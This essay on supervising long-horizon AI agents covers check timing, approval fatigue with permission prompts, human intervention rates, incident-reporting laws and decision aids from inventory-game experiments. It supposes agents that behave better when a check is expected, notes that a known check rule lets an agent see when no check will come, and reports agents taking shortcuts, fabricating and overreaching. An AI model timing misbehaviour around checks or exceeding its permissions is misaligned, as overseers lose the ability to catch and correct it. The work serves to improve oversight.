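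Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate of an agent's accuracy as it works, so that checks become rarer as it succeeds. One way is to start with an imaginary record of, say, 9 successes and 1 failure, and add each real result to the count. The billing agent makes 20 changes a day, 3 of them defective, so its true accuracy is 85 percent. After 30 days without a visible failure, the count would be 609 successes and 1 failure, and the estimated accuracy 99.8 percent. Following this schedule, the overseer would check less often just before the failures began. She could avoid this by counting a change as a success only once it is older than the surfacing lag, if she knows how long that is.

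The failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* typically went wrong early and left evidence in the log, so early checks might have helped. But an overseer who sees only the current screen at a checkpoint could miss that evidence. An independent judge that reads the log was among the controls that would have covered most of the failures.

### Regular or random checks?

So far the agent has behaved the same way whether or not a check was coming. People often don't, which is why inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best timing for a regulator who inspects a firm. The firm's product quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. Effort costs money, and buyers pay according to the firm's reputation, which depends on what the inspections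 reveal.

An inspection gives the regulator information, and the prospect of one gives the firm a reason to make an effort. If information matters most, inspections should be regular, because the regulator would learn little from a second inspection right after the first and does better to wait until she is less certain about quality. If incentives matter most, inspections should be random, with the same chance of one at every moment, because a firm that knows the date can neglect quality for months and fix it just before the inspection. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene inspections as an example of random inspection and aircraft maintenance checks, due every 400 to 600 flight hours, as an example of regular inspection.

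When both matter, the best policy combines them. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period. When that period ends, she inspects some firms at once and puts the rest on a list, from which she picks at random. An overseer could similarly leave an agent alone for a few hours after each check, then check it with the same probability in every later hour.

Random checks cost more than evenly spaced ones if the agent doesn't change its behavior in response to the schedule. When checks come at completely random times, a visible error goes unnoticed for *T* hours on average instead of *T*/2, because it is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With the earlier numbers and no lag, the best average interval becomes 5 hours and the cost rises from $5.66 to $8.00 an hour. Checking at one random moment in each block of about six and a half hours lowers the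 cost to $6.11 an hour. However, an agent that knew this rule could tell, after a check early in a block, that no other would come until the next block began.

It isn't clear how well the theory applies to AI agents. An agent has no reputation that buyers pay for, and its behaviour may not depend on when it expects a check. Most errors in the failed runs described earlier were wrong decisions or fabrications, and nothing suggests that the agents timed them to avoid inspection. For such errors, regular checks are more efficient. Random checks are a precaution against an agent that behaves better when it expects a check.

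The theory also assumes that an inspection reveals the firm's current quality. An overseer with a complete log can see everything the agent did since the last check, including a shortcut taken just after it. Surprise therefore matters less, provided that she reads the whole log and the agent can't alter it. Neither kind of timing exposes a latent error, a problem that Varas and colleagues leave out by assuming that inspections always reveal the truth.

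### When more reports lead to worse decisions

An overseer might do better to check less often, even if checking took no time or effort. Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, ran four experiments in which people managed a shop's stock while demand varied at random. More frequent feedback made people's decisions worse, because they concentrated on the latest results and compared too few of the earlier ones.

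MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first experiment. In two 30-day games, 76 students ordered a perishable product every day, twice a week or once a week, and then saw the demand. All of them saw sales figures for each day, but those who received the figures daily earned less, especially when demand varied widely. Those students could also change their orders more often, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the figures more often does harm by itself.

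The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose its visible errors average 3 a day, with random variation, and a new instruction cuts the average to 2. An overseer who compares one day before the change with one day after it has a 41 percent chance of seeing no improvement. The chance falls to about 14 percent if she compares one week on each side, and to about 1 percent with four weeks on each side. Someone who judges the instruction every day will often drop it even though it works.

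Frequent feedback can also help people learn if they get enough of it. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes an experiment by the economist Cary Deck with a similar inventory problem. Participants saw a new result every few seconds and could change their order at any time. After hundreds of results, they made better decisions. Earlier experiments with fewer rounds had not found this improvement. One lucky or unlucky result matters less when hundreds of others follow within minutes.

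In both experiments, people saw the effect of each order before placing the next. An overseer of a long-horizon agent seldom gets hundreds of quick results, and if results arrive 30 days late, even a month of daily reports may describe work done before her latest correction. She can still check daily for serious failures that need immediate action, but the experiments suggest that she should wait for more evidence before changing a rule in response to small differences. Waiting also leaves her with older information, which makes strong corrections riskier, as in the refund example.

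Shortening the delay seems to help more reliably than supplying more data. *Supply Chain Decision Making* reports an experiment based on the beer game in which faster order and delivery cycles made the supply chain more efficient, but sharing customers' sales figures with all the players didn't always help.

### Approving without reading

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which can mean hundreds of checks a day. Mitchell and colleagues call it approval fatigue when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They then put almost no effort into each check, which makes it almost useless as oversight.

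The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks with its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

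The decline fits approval fatigue, but about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue can't explain most of those approvals. The testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, or assumed that the study wouldn't let them do real damage. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The study is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, but it probably overstates how often developers would do so with their own files.

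In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and people may reject a plan simply because they want something different. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a lower but still substantial failure rate. In this randomised experiment, people who answered permission prompts approved 96 of 238 overreaching agent actions (40 percent). Among the first 94 participants analysed, those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who relied on prompts, though only 16 people were in the rule-writing group.

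Many people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that a problem with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, an agent may request permission to run a setup script without showing what the script will do, so even an attentive overseer could approve it by mistake.

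In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. The study warns that a long record of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. A system that used this record to decide which permissions to ask for could stop asking about the actions that users had been approving without reading the prompts.

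There may be a best number of actions to send a reviewer, as well as a best interval between checks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, compares a filter that sends a reviewer the five most suspicious actions each day with one that sends her 500. Suppose a harmful action is among the five 60 percent of the time, and she catches it 90 percent of the time when she has only five to read. She then stops 54 percent of harmful actions. If the 500 include 99 percent of harmful actions but she catches only a tenth of those, she stops about 10 percent. These percentages are invented, and how quickly a real reviewer's attention falls would have to be measured in experiments with people.

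### How often people step in

The best broad evidence on actual practice in 2025 comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), which surveyed people building agents and analysed 86 systems in use or on trial. In 68 percent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent, fewer than five. Respondents answered this question for only 60 of the 86 systems, and the researchers recruited many of them through events and their own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

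Frequent intervention limits how much an agent can do before someone looks, but it doesn't shorten the surfacing lag. If an overseer stopped the billing agent after every ten changes, she would check it twice a day and find nothing wrong 60 times before the first invoice failed. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had this problem with insurance approvals and learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. That team and another used a model to score the agent's answers, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and had people review a random sample of the rest. Random sampling is useful even if inspection never changes the agent's behavior, because it can reveal mistakes the scoring model missed.

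Developers who use coding agents seem to approve individual actions less often and interrupt more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

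Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although people who use the tool for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Interrupting also works only for problems that show while the agent is running. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Users commonly interrupted to supply missing technical information or because Claude was slow or doing too much, and a defect that surfaces a month later would not prompt them to interrupt.

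The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is uncertain, but the billing agent's defective code passes its tests, so the agent may have no more reason than the overseer to stop and ask.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of whether they work. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents carry out ordinary research tasks. They distinguish steering, which sets an agent's goals and limits before it starts, from monitoring during the run and auditing afterwards. The laboratory's researchers mostly audited, running agents on prepared tasks and then examining the results and logs. In some tasks that looked complete, the agent had taken a shortcut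 or matched up data wrongly.

Monitoring can catch only what is visible during the run. An audit can come late enough to include the consequences, but the damage may already have happened. Steering can prevent an error before it does harm, as long as the overseer knows what to rule out. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it, and that users must understand the system, see its work and have real control before they can intervene in time. Their fieldwork supports this with detailed cases from one laboratory but doesn't measure how much each condition improves oversight.

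They also warn that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when it is usually right. The inspection formula yields fewer checks for such an agent, which saves money only if the overseer stays attentive during each one.

Official thinking has moved in a similar direction. A meeting of researchers, companies and governments in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include human oversight, keeping records that people can audit, monitoring agents while they run, and making sure someone can interrupt them.

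### When the legal clock starts

Laws on advanced AI set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these may not limit how long a harm can go unnoticed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

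Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when the harm happens. They therefore limit the time between discovery and reporting, but not how long the harm takes to surface or how long it takes someone to look. Under a 15-day rule, a developer that discovers a January incident in August still has 15 days to report it. Many incidents fall outside these laws, however. A run of wrong invoices, for instance, would not normally count as a critical safety incident.

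It is reasonable for reporting deadlines to start at discovery, because nobody can report an incident they don't know about. But a developer that checks less often also discovers incidents later, so its deadlines start later too. California requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which lets outsiders question those procedures, but it doesn't specify how often developers must check.

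## Which decision aids correct the neglect of delays?

A well-timed check shows an overseer only the problems that have surfaced. To decide what to do next, she must also consider pending corrections and latent defects. A decision aid might show her this information, forecast what will happen, advise her what to do, or teach her how such systems behave. Researchers have tested many such aids, mostly on students playing business games rather than on people overseeing AI agents. Most of the tests measured overall performance, which can improve even when people don't take more account of the delay.

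### Showing people what is in the pipeline

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether beer game players do better when they can see one another's stocks. They first removed a common excuse for erratic ordering by telling players that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases a week, with every number equally likely. A notice in the room reminded them throughout. With demand this stable, a player who has reached a suitable stock only needs to order whatever her customer has just ordered. Orders at the factory should then vary no more than orders at the shop.

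The swings grew in 27 of the 33 links between neighbouring players. On average, the 44 students cut their orders by 0.24 cases for each extra case in stock, but by only 0.03 for each extra case already on order, about an eighth as much. In Sterman's earlier games, players responded to cases on order about a third as much as to cases in stock.

Another 44 students then played the same game with a bar chart showing the stock or backlog of all four players. The table gives the variance of their weekly orders, which measures how far the orders spread around their average.

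| Player | Without the chart | With the chart | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

The chart helped distributors and factories, but it didn't correct their neglect of the supply line. Of the 44 players who had it, 42 still gave beer on order less weight than beer in stock, and the average weights barely changed. Croson and Donohue suggest that players far from the customer used the chart to see a shortage developing at the shop and prepare for the orders it would cause. Much of the swing remained, as the variance of the factory's orders was still more than five times that of demand, which is about 6.7 when demand is spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 8.

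The overall reduction is also less certain than the published p-value of 0.028 suggests. That value matches a one-sided test, whereas a two-sided test gives about 0.055. The calculation also treats the four members of a team as independent, although each responds to the others' orders.

The chart left out beer in transit, which is what players neglect most. Sterman's capital-investment game comes closer to testing a display of pending orders, because its screen showed the capacity already on order. Most players still gave it little or no weight. In another production and inventory game, researchers randomly assigned players to one of four screens that showed the production delay in different ways, and saw no clear effect on the players' performance. The players, who thought aloud as they played, developed a simplified rule that worked in that game but would have failed if its settings had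 changed.

Suppose one agent writes code, another tests it and a third releases it to customers. By analogy with the factory players, an overseer of the releasing agent might benefit from seeing that 200 changes are waiting to be tested, because she could prepare for them. It is less clear that a list of her own recent corrections would stop her from issuing too many more.

### Tables, graphs and redesigned screens

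People might neglect delays because the information is presented in a form that is hard to use. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002) tested this in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* by giving people who managed an inventory either tables or graphs of their results. Those with graphs performed better, but those with tables showed stronger signs of learning. The two groups took about the same time to respond.

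The reasons players recorded for their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complex but couldn't deal with it effectively in either format. A label reminding an overseer that results arrive 30 days late may therefore be of little use unless she also knows what the delay implies for today's decision.

Bois's *Decision Support Within Complex Systems* describes two attempts to improve the screen in the capital-investment game. Richardson and Rohrbaugh (1990) added figures that players would otherwise have had to work out, including how much capacity they were losing to wear and how far short they were. Half the players improved and half did worse. Howie, Sy and colleagues (2000) put all the information on a single screen. They concluded that better presentation improves scores, although Bois considers their results mixed. Their players knew little about how the game worked beforehand,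 and their knowledge was still far from complete after they had used the screen with all the information on it.

Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, compared a running measure of overall performance with feedback on only the system's latest state. People improved with practice in both cases, but those who saw only the latest state did better and looked at the feedback more. This makes sense when actions take effect quickly, because a long running total barely changes after each decision. But when failures take a long time to surface, the latest ones result from old decisions, so an overseer who focused on them might still correct the wrong thing.

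Hsiao's (1999) literature review, *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, called most of the evidence on interfaces as decision aids "still controversial". The later experiments give some reason to prefer graphs, but they don't identify a display that reliably makes people allow for a delay.

### Forecasting what corrections will do

A large ship takes a long time to turn, and a chemical plant may respond slowly when an operator opens a valve. A predictor display helps by drawing the path that the ship or plant will follow over the next few minutes if the operator does nothing more. It calculates the path from the current state, the controls already applied and a model of how the system responds. The Smith predictor does a similar calculation for an automatic controller, but a predictor display leaves the decision to a person.

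Suppose the refund agent's latest reports are 10 days old and show that it was 100 points too lenient. The overseer has since tightened its setting by 60 points. A predictor display would show the reported error falling to 40 over the next 10 days. If she considered a further 100-point correction, the display would show the agent ending up 60 points too strict. She would not have to remember her earlier corrections or add them up.

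The display's forecast depends on its model of how the agent responds to corrections. If each correction has only half of its assumed effect, the agent is still 70 points too lenient, and an overseer who trusts the display will correct it too little. Engineers can measure how a ship responds to its rudder, and the response stays fairly similar from one voyage to the next. An instruction to a language model, however, may work differently from the last one and may stop working when the company changes the model. Predictor displays therefore suit a numerical setting with a stable effect better than a set of written instructions.

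### Explanations and advice

Instead of forecasting the future, an aid can explain how the system works. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, compared three kinds of help for people managing simulated software projects:

- Outcome feedback reported the project's results as numbers.
- Cognitive feedback plotted how the important variables had changed over time and summarised them in a table.
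- Feedforward was an hour of training before the task began.

People given cognitive feedback performed best, followed by those given feedforward, while those given outcome feedback performed poorly. Goodwin (1991), in *Feedback in dynamic decision making*, a thesis supervised by the same two researchers, also found that cognitive feedback worked best in a software-project game. The thesis may describe part of the same research, so it adds little independent support. The ranking doesn't show that explanations work better than advance warning in general, because the cognitive feedback group had graphs available throughout the task, while the feedforward group had to remember a single training session.

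The poor result for outcome feedback matters because such feedback is the help overseers usually get. *Exploration of Outcome Feedback* notes that researchers had mostly assumed it was useful. Every task of this kind shows people the results of their decisions, so few experiments had tested whether seeing those results helps them improve.

#### What happened when the help stopped

*Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment* (Langley, 1995) tested whether people still do well after losing a decision aid. Sixty-four management students played six games as oil producers, deciding each year for 25 simulated years how much new capacity to approve. A control group saw only its results. The other students also had explanations of how the industry worked, help with forming a decision rule, or both, but only in the first three games.

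The students with extra help earned more in those three games. Their performance then levelled off or declined slightly while the control group kept improving, and by the sixth game the two groups differed little. Among students who had explanations of how the industry worked, 56 percent beat a benchmark strategy in the third and fourth games, but 35 percent did in the sixth.

These percentages are imprecise because each group had about 16 students. Langley's statistical tests also seem to treat all 384 games as independent, although each student played six of them. The pattern could mean that students depended on the help, or that it taught them early what the other students learned later. Langley planned another experiment that kept the help for all six games, which would better separate these explanations.

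Many students hardly used the help. In the first game, students spent an average of 7.2 minutes on the help screens, and some never opened them. By the third game, the average had fallen to 1.4 minutes. An overseer supervising dozens of agents might spend even less time reading explanations.

#### Advice before a battle

Military commanders face delays in carrying out orders and in receiving reports. In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*, Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger had students defend an airfield ten times in a video game. Before each battle, half the students read ten pieces of advice from an experienced army officer, such as to deal at once with any attack helicopters.

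The advice did not reliably improve students' predictions or how often they won. By the last five battles, students who had read it were winning faster, but that comparison seems to include only 13 people. The main analysis covered only 18 students. It excluded two who had lost every battle and, judging by the reported numbers, two others who were not in the final groups of nine. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. In an earlier experiment by Gonzalez (2005), which the paper cites, feedforward improved learning and retention, while outcome feedback had no effect.

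Advice can also distract people from the task. In *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, Lerch and Harter (2001) distinguish monitoring a system from choosing what to do about it, and note that the two compete for attention when decisions can't wait. They tested ways of freeing people's attention and of giving them feedback or forecasts, and found that some kinds of support made performance worse. An overseer who has to stop an agent within seconds may therefore be better off without an extra chart, even if the same chart would help her plan next week's corrections.

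#### A rule on a card

People don't have to understand a system fully if they have a good rule to follow. Bois gave some players of the capital-investment game a card with this rule from Richardson and Rohrbaugh:

order = 2 × depreciation + ½ × shortfall − capital already on order.

To calculate an order, the player starts with twice the capacity lost to wear in each two-year period, adds half the amount by which all unfilled orders exceed capacity, and subtracts the entire supply line.

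At the start of the game, capacity is 500, of which 50 wears out each period, and 50 is already on order. The rule gives an order of 100 + 0 − 50 = 50, which keeps the system in balance. When the consumer goods industry raises its orders from 450 to 500, total unfilled orders reach 550 and the shortfall is 50. The rule then gives 100 + 25 − 50 = 75. A player who ignored the 50 already on order would order 125.

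Some players also worked through a new on-screen tutorial about keeping the system in balance. Bois randomly assigned 150 students to receive the card, the tutorial, both or neither, and later excluded 12 with extremely poor scores. Each aid significantly improved scores averaged over two games, though both effects were close to the usual threshold for significance. Within individual games, the only significant effect was that of the card in the second game.

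A player who followed the card exactly would have scored 67, where lower is better and the optimum is 19. A typical score across all four groups was about 550. Bois saw some players throw the card away and others stop using it partway through. The card was unclear about what to do with negative numbers, so some players may have misunderstood it rather than rejected it.

Both aids significantly helped the half of the students who strongly agreed that they had done their best, but neither clearly helped the rest. Bois concludes that low motivation can hide the effect of a useful aid. That may be right, but students rated their effort after playing, so those with good scores may have been more willing to say they had tried hard.

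The card is the most direct attempt here to correct delay neglect, because its rule is to subtract everything on order. But it works only if the amounts are known and each unit on order will eventually deliver one unit of capacity. Before an overseer can subtract the effect of three pending instructions from a shortfall of 50 refund errors, she needs an estimate of how many errors those instructions will prevent.

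### Teaching people about accumulation

Training could help an overseer in situations that no one has built an aid for. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested students in an introductory course at MIT who had taken two classes on stocks and flows, along with reading and an assignment. A week after the assignment was due, they had to draw the number of people in a shop over time from a graph of people entering and leaving.

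Of the 167 students in the analysis, 25 percent drew the wrong shape. In the previous year's class, which Cronin and colleagues had given the same task on the first day, 46 percent had done so. The improvement depended on the difficulty of the problem:

| Flows shown | Wrong before the course (2007 class) | Wrong after the course (2008 class) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21% | 15% |
| Changing in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
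| Changing along a curve | 64% | 41% |

The difference for constant flows could be due to chance. Among all students, the share who wrongly made the stock follow its inflow or net flow fell from 33 to 13 percent.

The comparison group was a class from a different year, so students couldn't do better just by remembering the test. The two classes had similar backgrounds and the same teacher, so the course probably caused much of the improvement. But the students took the test in a classroom where they had just been studying stocks and flows. Sterman leaves open whether they would recognise the same problem at work, or remember the lesson a year later.

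Experiencing the effects of a neglected supply line in the beer game doesn't seem to have taught students the general principle. Of the students who took both of that year's tests, 91 percent had already played the game, most of them about a year earlier, and having played it made no difference to their results. However, so few students hadn't played that the comparison is weak.

#### A question beforehand

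An aid that is much easier to provide is a prompt to think analytically just before a task. In *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan tested this with 400 people. Those who answered an analytical question immediately before the department-store task were significantly more likely to answer its stock questions correctly.

This fits the evidence that some people know the rule for accumulation but don't think to apply it. A form for approving an agent's changes could include a similar prompt, such as "Which of last month's changes haven't been used by any customer yet?" The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, and an overseer who sees the same question on every form might soon stop thinking about it.

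#### From a drawing to a control task

Controlling a system is harder than drawing the right curve because an overseer has to decide repeatedly, account for her earlier decisions, and often act before she knows their results. Few studies have tested whether training carries over to such tasks, or even to problems with a delay, and their findings are discouraging.

Sterman describes three experiments by Pala and Vennix (2005). In one, students on a system dynamics course improved more on the department-store task than students on a research methods course. In another, students worked on the factory problem, in which production takes four weeks to respond to an increase in orders, and did significantly worse after a full semester of system dynamics than before it. In the third, students made no significant progress on a problem about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The factory experiment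 had no control group, so the course may not have caused the decline, but the result doesn't suggest that the course taught students to allow for a delay.

Sterman also describes a study by Jensen (2008), in which people tried to bring simulated populations of rabbits and foxes into balance. The 15 system dynamics students succeeded about as often as 22 engineering students and 10 first-year students at another university, although the groups used different strategies. The groups were small and differed in many other ways, so the study can't rule out a benefit from training in system dynamics.

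Bois's tutorial is the best evidence that training can help, since it improved scores in a control task with a supply line. But it taught players about the game they were about to play. Training for overseers may therefore work better if it uses failures from their own agents, with the real lags, rather than covering delays in general.

### When accurate information makes choices worse

An aid can be accurate and still push people towards quick returns. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don’t want to know what you’re missing*, had 78 students choose between two buttons 250 times. The buttons were marked only A and B, but one was better in the short term and the other in the long term. Apart from small random variations, they paid

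short-term button: 30 + 7*h* points

long-term button: 10 + 7*h* points,

where *h* is how many of the last ten choices were for the long-term button. The short-term button always pays 20 points more at once. But each press of the long-term button adds 7 points to each of the next ten payoffs, or 70 in total, so it gains 50 points overall. Someone who always chose the long-term button would end up earning 80 points a time, compared with 30 for someone who always chose the other.

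One group saw only the points they had earned. A second group also saw the forgone reward, the points the other button would have earned them. A third group saw false forgone rewards that made the long-term button look like the better choice in the short term too.

| Information after each choice | Long-term choices | Share of possible points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 49% | 67% |
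| Own reward and true forgone reward | 21% | 51% |
| Own reward and false forgone reward | 90% | 93% |

The true information was relevant but covered only the current choice, so every time students chose the long-term button, they saw that the other one would have earned them more. In this group, 19 percent tried the long-term button once and never chose it again, which nobody did in the other groups. The false information improved students' choices, which shows that the students weren't simply confused by an extra number.

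Otto and Love report a standardised effect of about 5 for the harm from the true information, but they appear to have calculated it using standard errors instead of standard deviations. Their test statistic implies an effect of about 1.1, which is still large.

A dashboard for AI agents could easily repeat this problem. It might report that an agent spent two hours writing tests and could have finished five more changes in that time. An overseer who sees this every day might tell the agent to stop writing tests, because the dashboard doesn't show the failures the tests will prevent next month. Adding an honest estimate of the time the tests will save later would be better than hiding the time spent on them.

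### Building such aids for overseers of AI agents

Three aids could address the neglect of delays directly: a count of pending corrections, an estimate of latent defects, and a projected outcome. For the billing overseer who introduces a new testing rule on day 31, they might look like this:

| Aid | What it would show on day 31 | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pending corrections | One new rule, with no effect on failures expected before day 61 | Every correction, and the surfacing lag |
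| Latent defects | About 87 defects that haven't surfaced | How often the agent makes errors, and how long they take to surface |
| Projected outcome | Three wrong invoices a day until day 60 | How the software will behave on future dates |

None of these experiments on displays, advice or training involved people overseeing AI agents. Showing people a projected outcome is the only aid with a close counterpart in the AI research discussed earlier, where ratings from people who saw simulated consequences helped train better shopping assistants. Those raters judged advice, however, and did not have to correct an agent repeatedly while earlier corrections were still taking effect.

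#### Counting corrections

Corrections that haven't taken effect yet are the easiest to record. Software could log each new instruction, including those from colleagues, with the date its effect should first be visible. The log can't show whether an instruction will work, and the expected date will be wrong if the overseer has misjudged the delay.

A bare count may not be enough, since players in the experiments often ignored a supply line that was on the screen. Turning the count into a forecast that the overseer can compare with what happens may help more. If the display forecasts three failures on day 40 and three occur, she can see that they are not evidence against the new rule.

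The display should also distinguish "no failures" from "not known yet". If failures take 30 days to appear, a day-40 chart of failures by the date of the faulty change would show none for changes made since day 10. Marking that period as unknown would make overseers less likely to assume that recent work is sound.

#### Estimating hidden defects

Latent defects are harder to count. One option is to have a specialist inspect a random sample of the agent's changes. At the end of day 30, the billing agent has made 600 changes, of which 90 are defective. If the specialist inspects 40 and finds 6 defects, the estimate is

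600 × 6/40 = 90.

The estimate happens to be exactly right, but the sample is small, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 35 to 180. The estimate also assumes that the specialist recognises every defect. If she recognises only half, she will find about 3 in the sample and estimate 45, and a larger sample won't correct that error.

Overseers can also use the timing of past failures to estimate how many defects have yet to surface. Suppose 40 percent of an agent's past defects surfaced within 10 days. If 12 defects have surfaced from a batch of work that is now 10 days old, the batch probably contained about 30 (12/0.4), so about 18 are still latent. Insurers make similar calculations for accidents that nobody has reported yet.

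This method works only if some defects surface early. If every defect took 30 days to surface, none would appear in the first 10 days, and the calculation would provide no information. The method also assumes that new defects surface on the same schedule as old ones, which may not be true after the company replaces the model or gives the agent a different kind of work.

#### Projecting an outcome

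A projected outcome could be the most useful aid because it shows the overseer the consequence itself, so she doesn't have to infer it from a count. Running the billing software with the date moved forward could show which invoices fail, but it is harder to project how a customer will react to an email or whether next year's programmers will understand the code. The overseer may not know which consequences the simulation leaves out, so a projection that shows no problems could give her false confidence.

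A projection that stops too soon can also favour the worse choice, even if its figures are accurate. If the billing agent skips its tests to make 25 changes a day instead of 20, a 10-day projection would show 50 more changes and no more failures. The true forgone rewards in Otto and Love's experiment likewise favoured the worse choice.

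## Would experts, practised overseers or AI monitors do better?

Most participants in these laboratory experiments were students, and many played a game only once. A company's overseers would have experience, colleagues and software to help them, so they may do better than the participants did.

Seniority alone doesn't seem to help much. Sterman's players included senior executives and company presidents, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which students and managers got comparable results in the beer game. But a manager who plays the game once is as new to it as a student, so practice at the same task might matter more than general experience.

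### Five product launches

In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had 122 people at MIT, about a tenth of them mid-career managers, launch a simulated product up to five times. In each game they set a price and a production capacity target every simulated quarter for nearly ten years. Capacity took a year on average to reach the target. Sales grew quickly as buyers recommended the product to others, then dropped once most potential customers owned one.

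One player's first game shows how the delay led to losses. He kept raising his target while sales boomed. Orders peaked in quarter 12, but his capacity peaked in quarter 18, just as orders reached their lowest point. By quarter 21 he had lost $475 million.

Paich and Sterman compared players' profits with those of a simple rule that extends recent sales growth into the future, adjusts capacity for unfilled orders and sets prices at a fixed margin over cost. The rule includes no forecast of the slump. Players' profits were 13 percent of the rule's in their first game and 63 percent in their fifth, when 17 percent of players did better than the rule.

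So practice helped, but it didn't noticeably reduce the extra harm in the harder games. These had stronger word of mouth or a longer-lasting product, which made the boom sharper or the slump deeper. If players had come to understand the market better, their results in the hard games should have started to catch up with those in the easy ones. Statistical tests showed no sign of this (p = 0.52 for word of mouth and 0.74 for product life), but scores varied so much that the tests could have missed a modest improvement.

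The players' decisions suggest that over the five games they instead learned to respond less to current sales and rely more on how large earlier markets had become. This worked because the number of potential customers was the same in every game. An overseer might similarly learn that her agent usually causes three failures a day, and then be misled by that number when the company replaces the model.

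The experiment varied the strength of the feedback but kept the construction delay the same, so it can't show whether practice would reduce the harm from a longer delay.

### Twenty games of beer

Fu and Gonzalez's *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* found much greater improvement. Twenty people each played the beer game 20 times as the distributor, while a computer played the other three roles. Half thought aloud during three of the games.

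| Average per player | Game 1 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 372 | 153 | 91 |
| Mentions of own stock or backlog | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Mentions of the supply line | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Remarks that planned ahead | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |

Costs fell by three-quarters, and players talked more about the beer on its way. The paper gives two different test statistics for the same cost comparison, so the size of the drop is more convincing than its stated statistical significance.

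Another 20 people saw a simpler screen that left out details they didn't need, such as the factory's stock. Their first game cost 218 on average, compared with 372 for the other group. By about the tenth game the two groups were doing equally well, so the simpler screen sped up early learning but didn't improve the final results.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Average performance improved with practice in both. Fu and Gonzalez didn't vary the difficulty of the game, so they couldn't test whether practice reduces the harm from stronger feedback.

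Fu and Gonzalez's players also had a task that was easier to learn. Demand rose, fell and recovered in the same order every time, and only the dates shifted, by up to two weeks either way, so some of their planning was predicting a change they had seen before. Their simulated partners didn't amplify the swings, whereas in the product launches a player who cut prices or added capacity made the boom stronger. They also had 20 games to learn from, compared with five in the product launches. Still, memory of the demand pattern doesn't explain why they paid more attention to the supply line, so people can probably learn to stop neglecting it, at least in one familiar system.

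### How much practice an overseer gets

Twenty 52-week games would take 20 years in real time. An overseer who waits 30 days for results before changing a rule again can try about 12 rules a year. If the company replaces the model every four months, she can try only four on each model.

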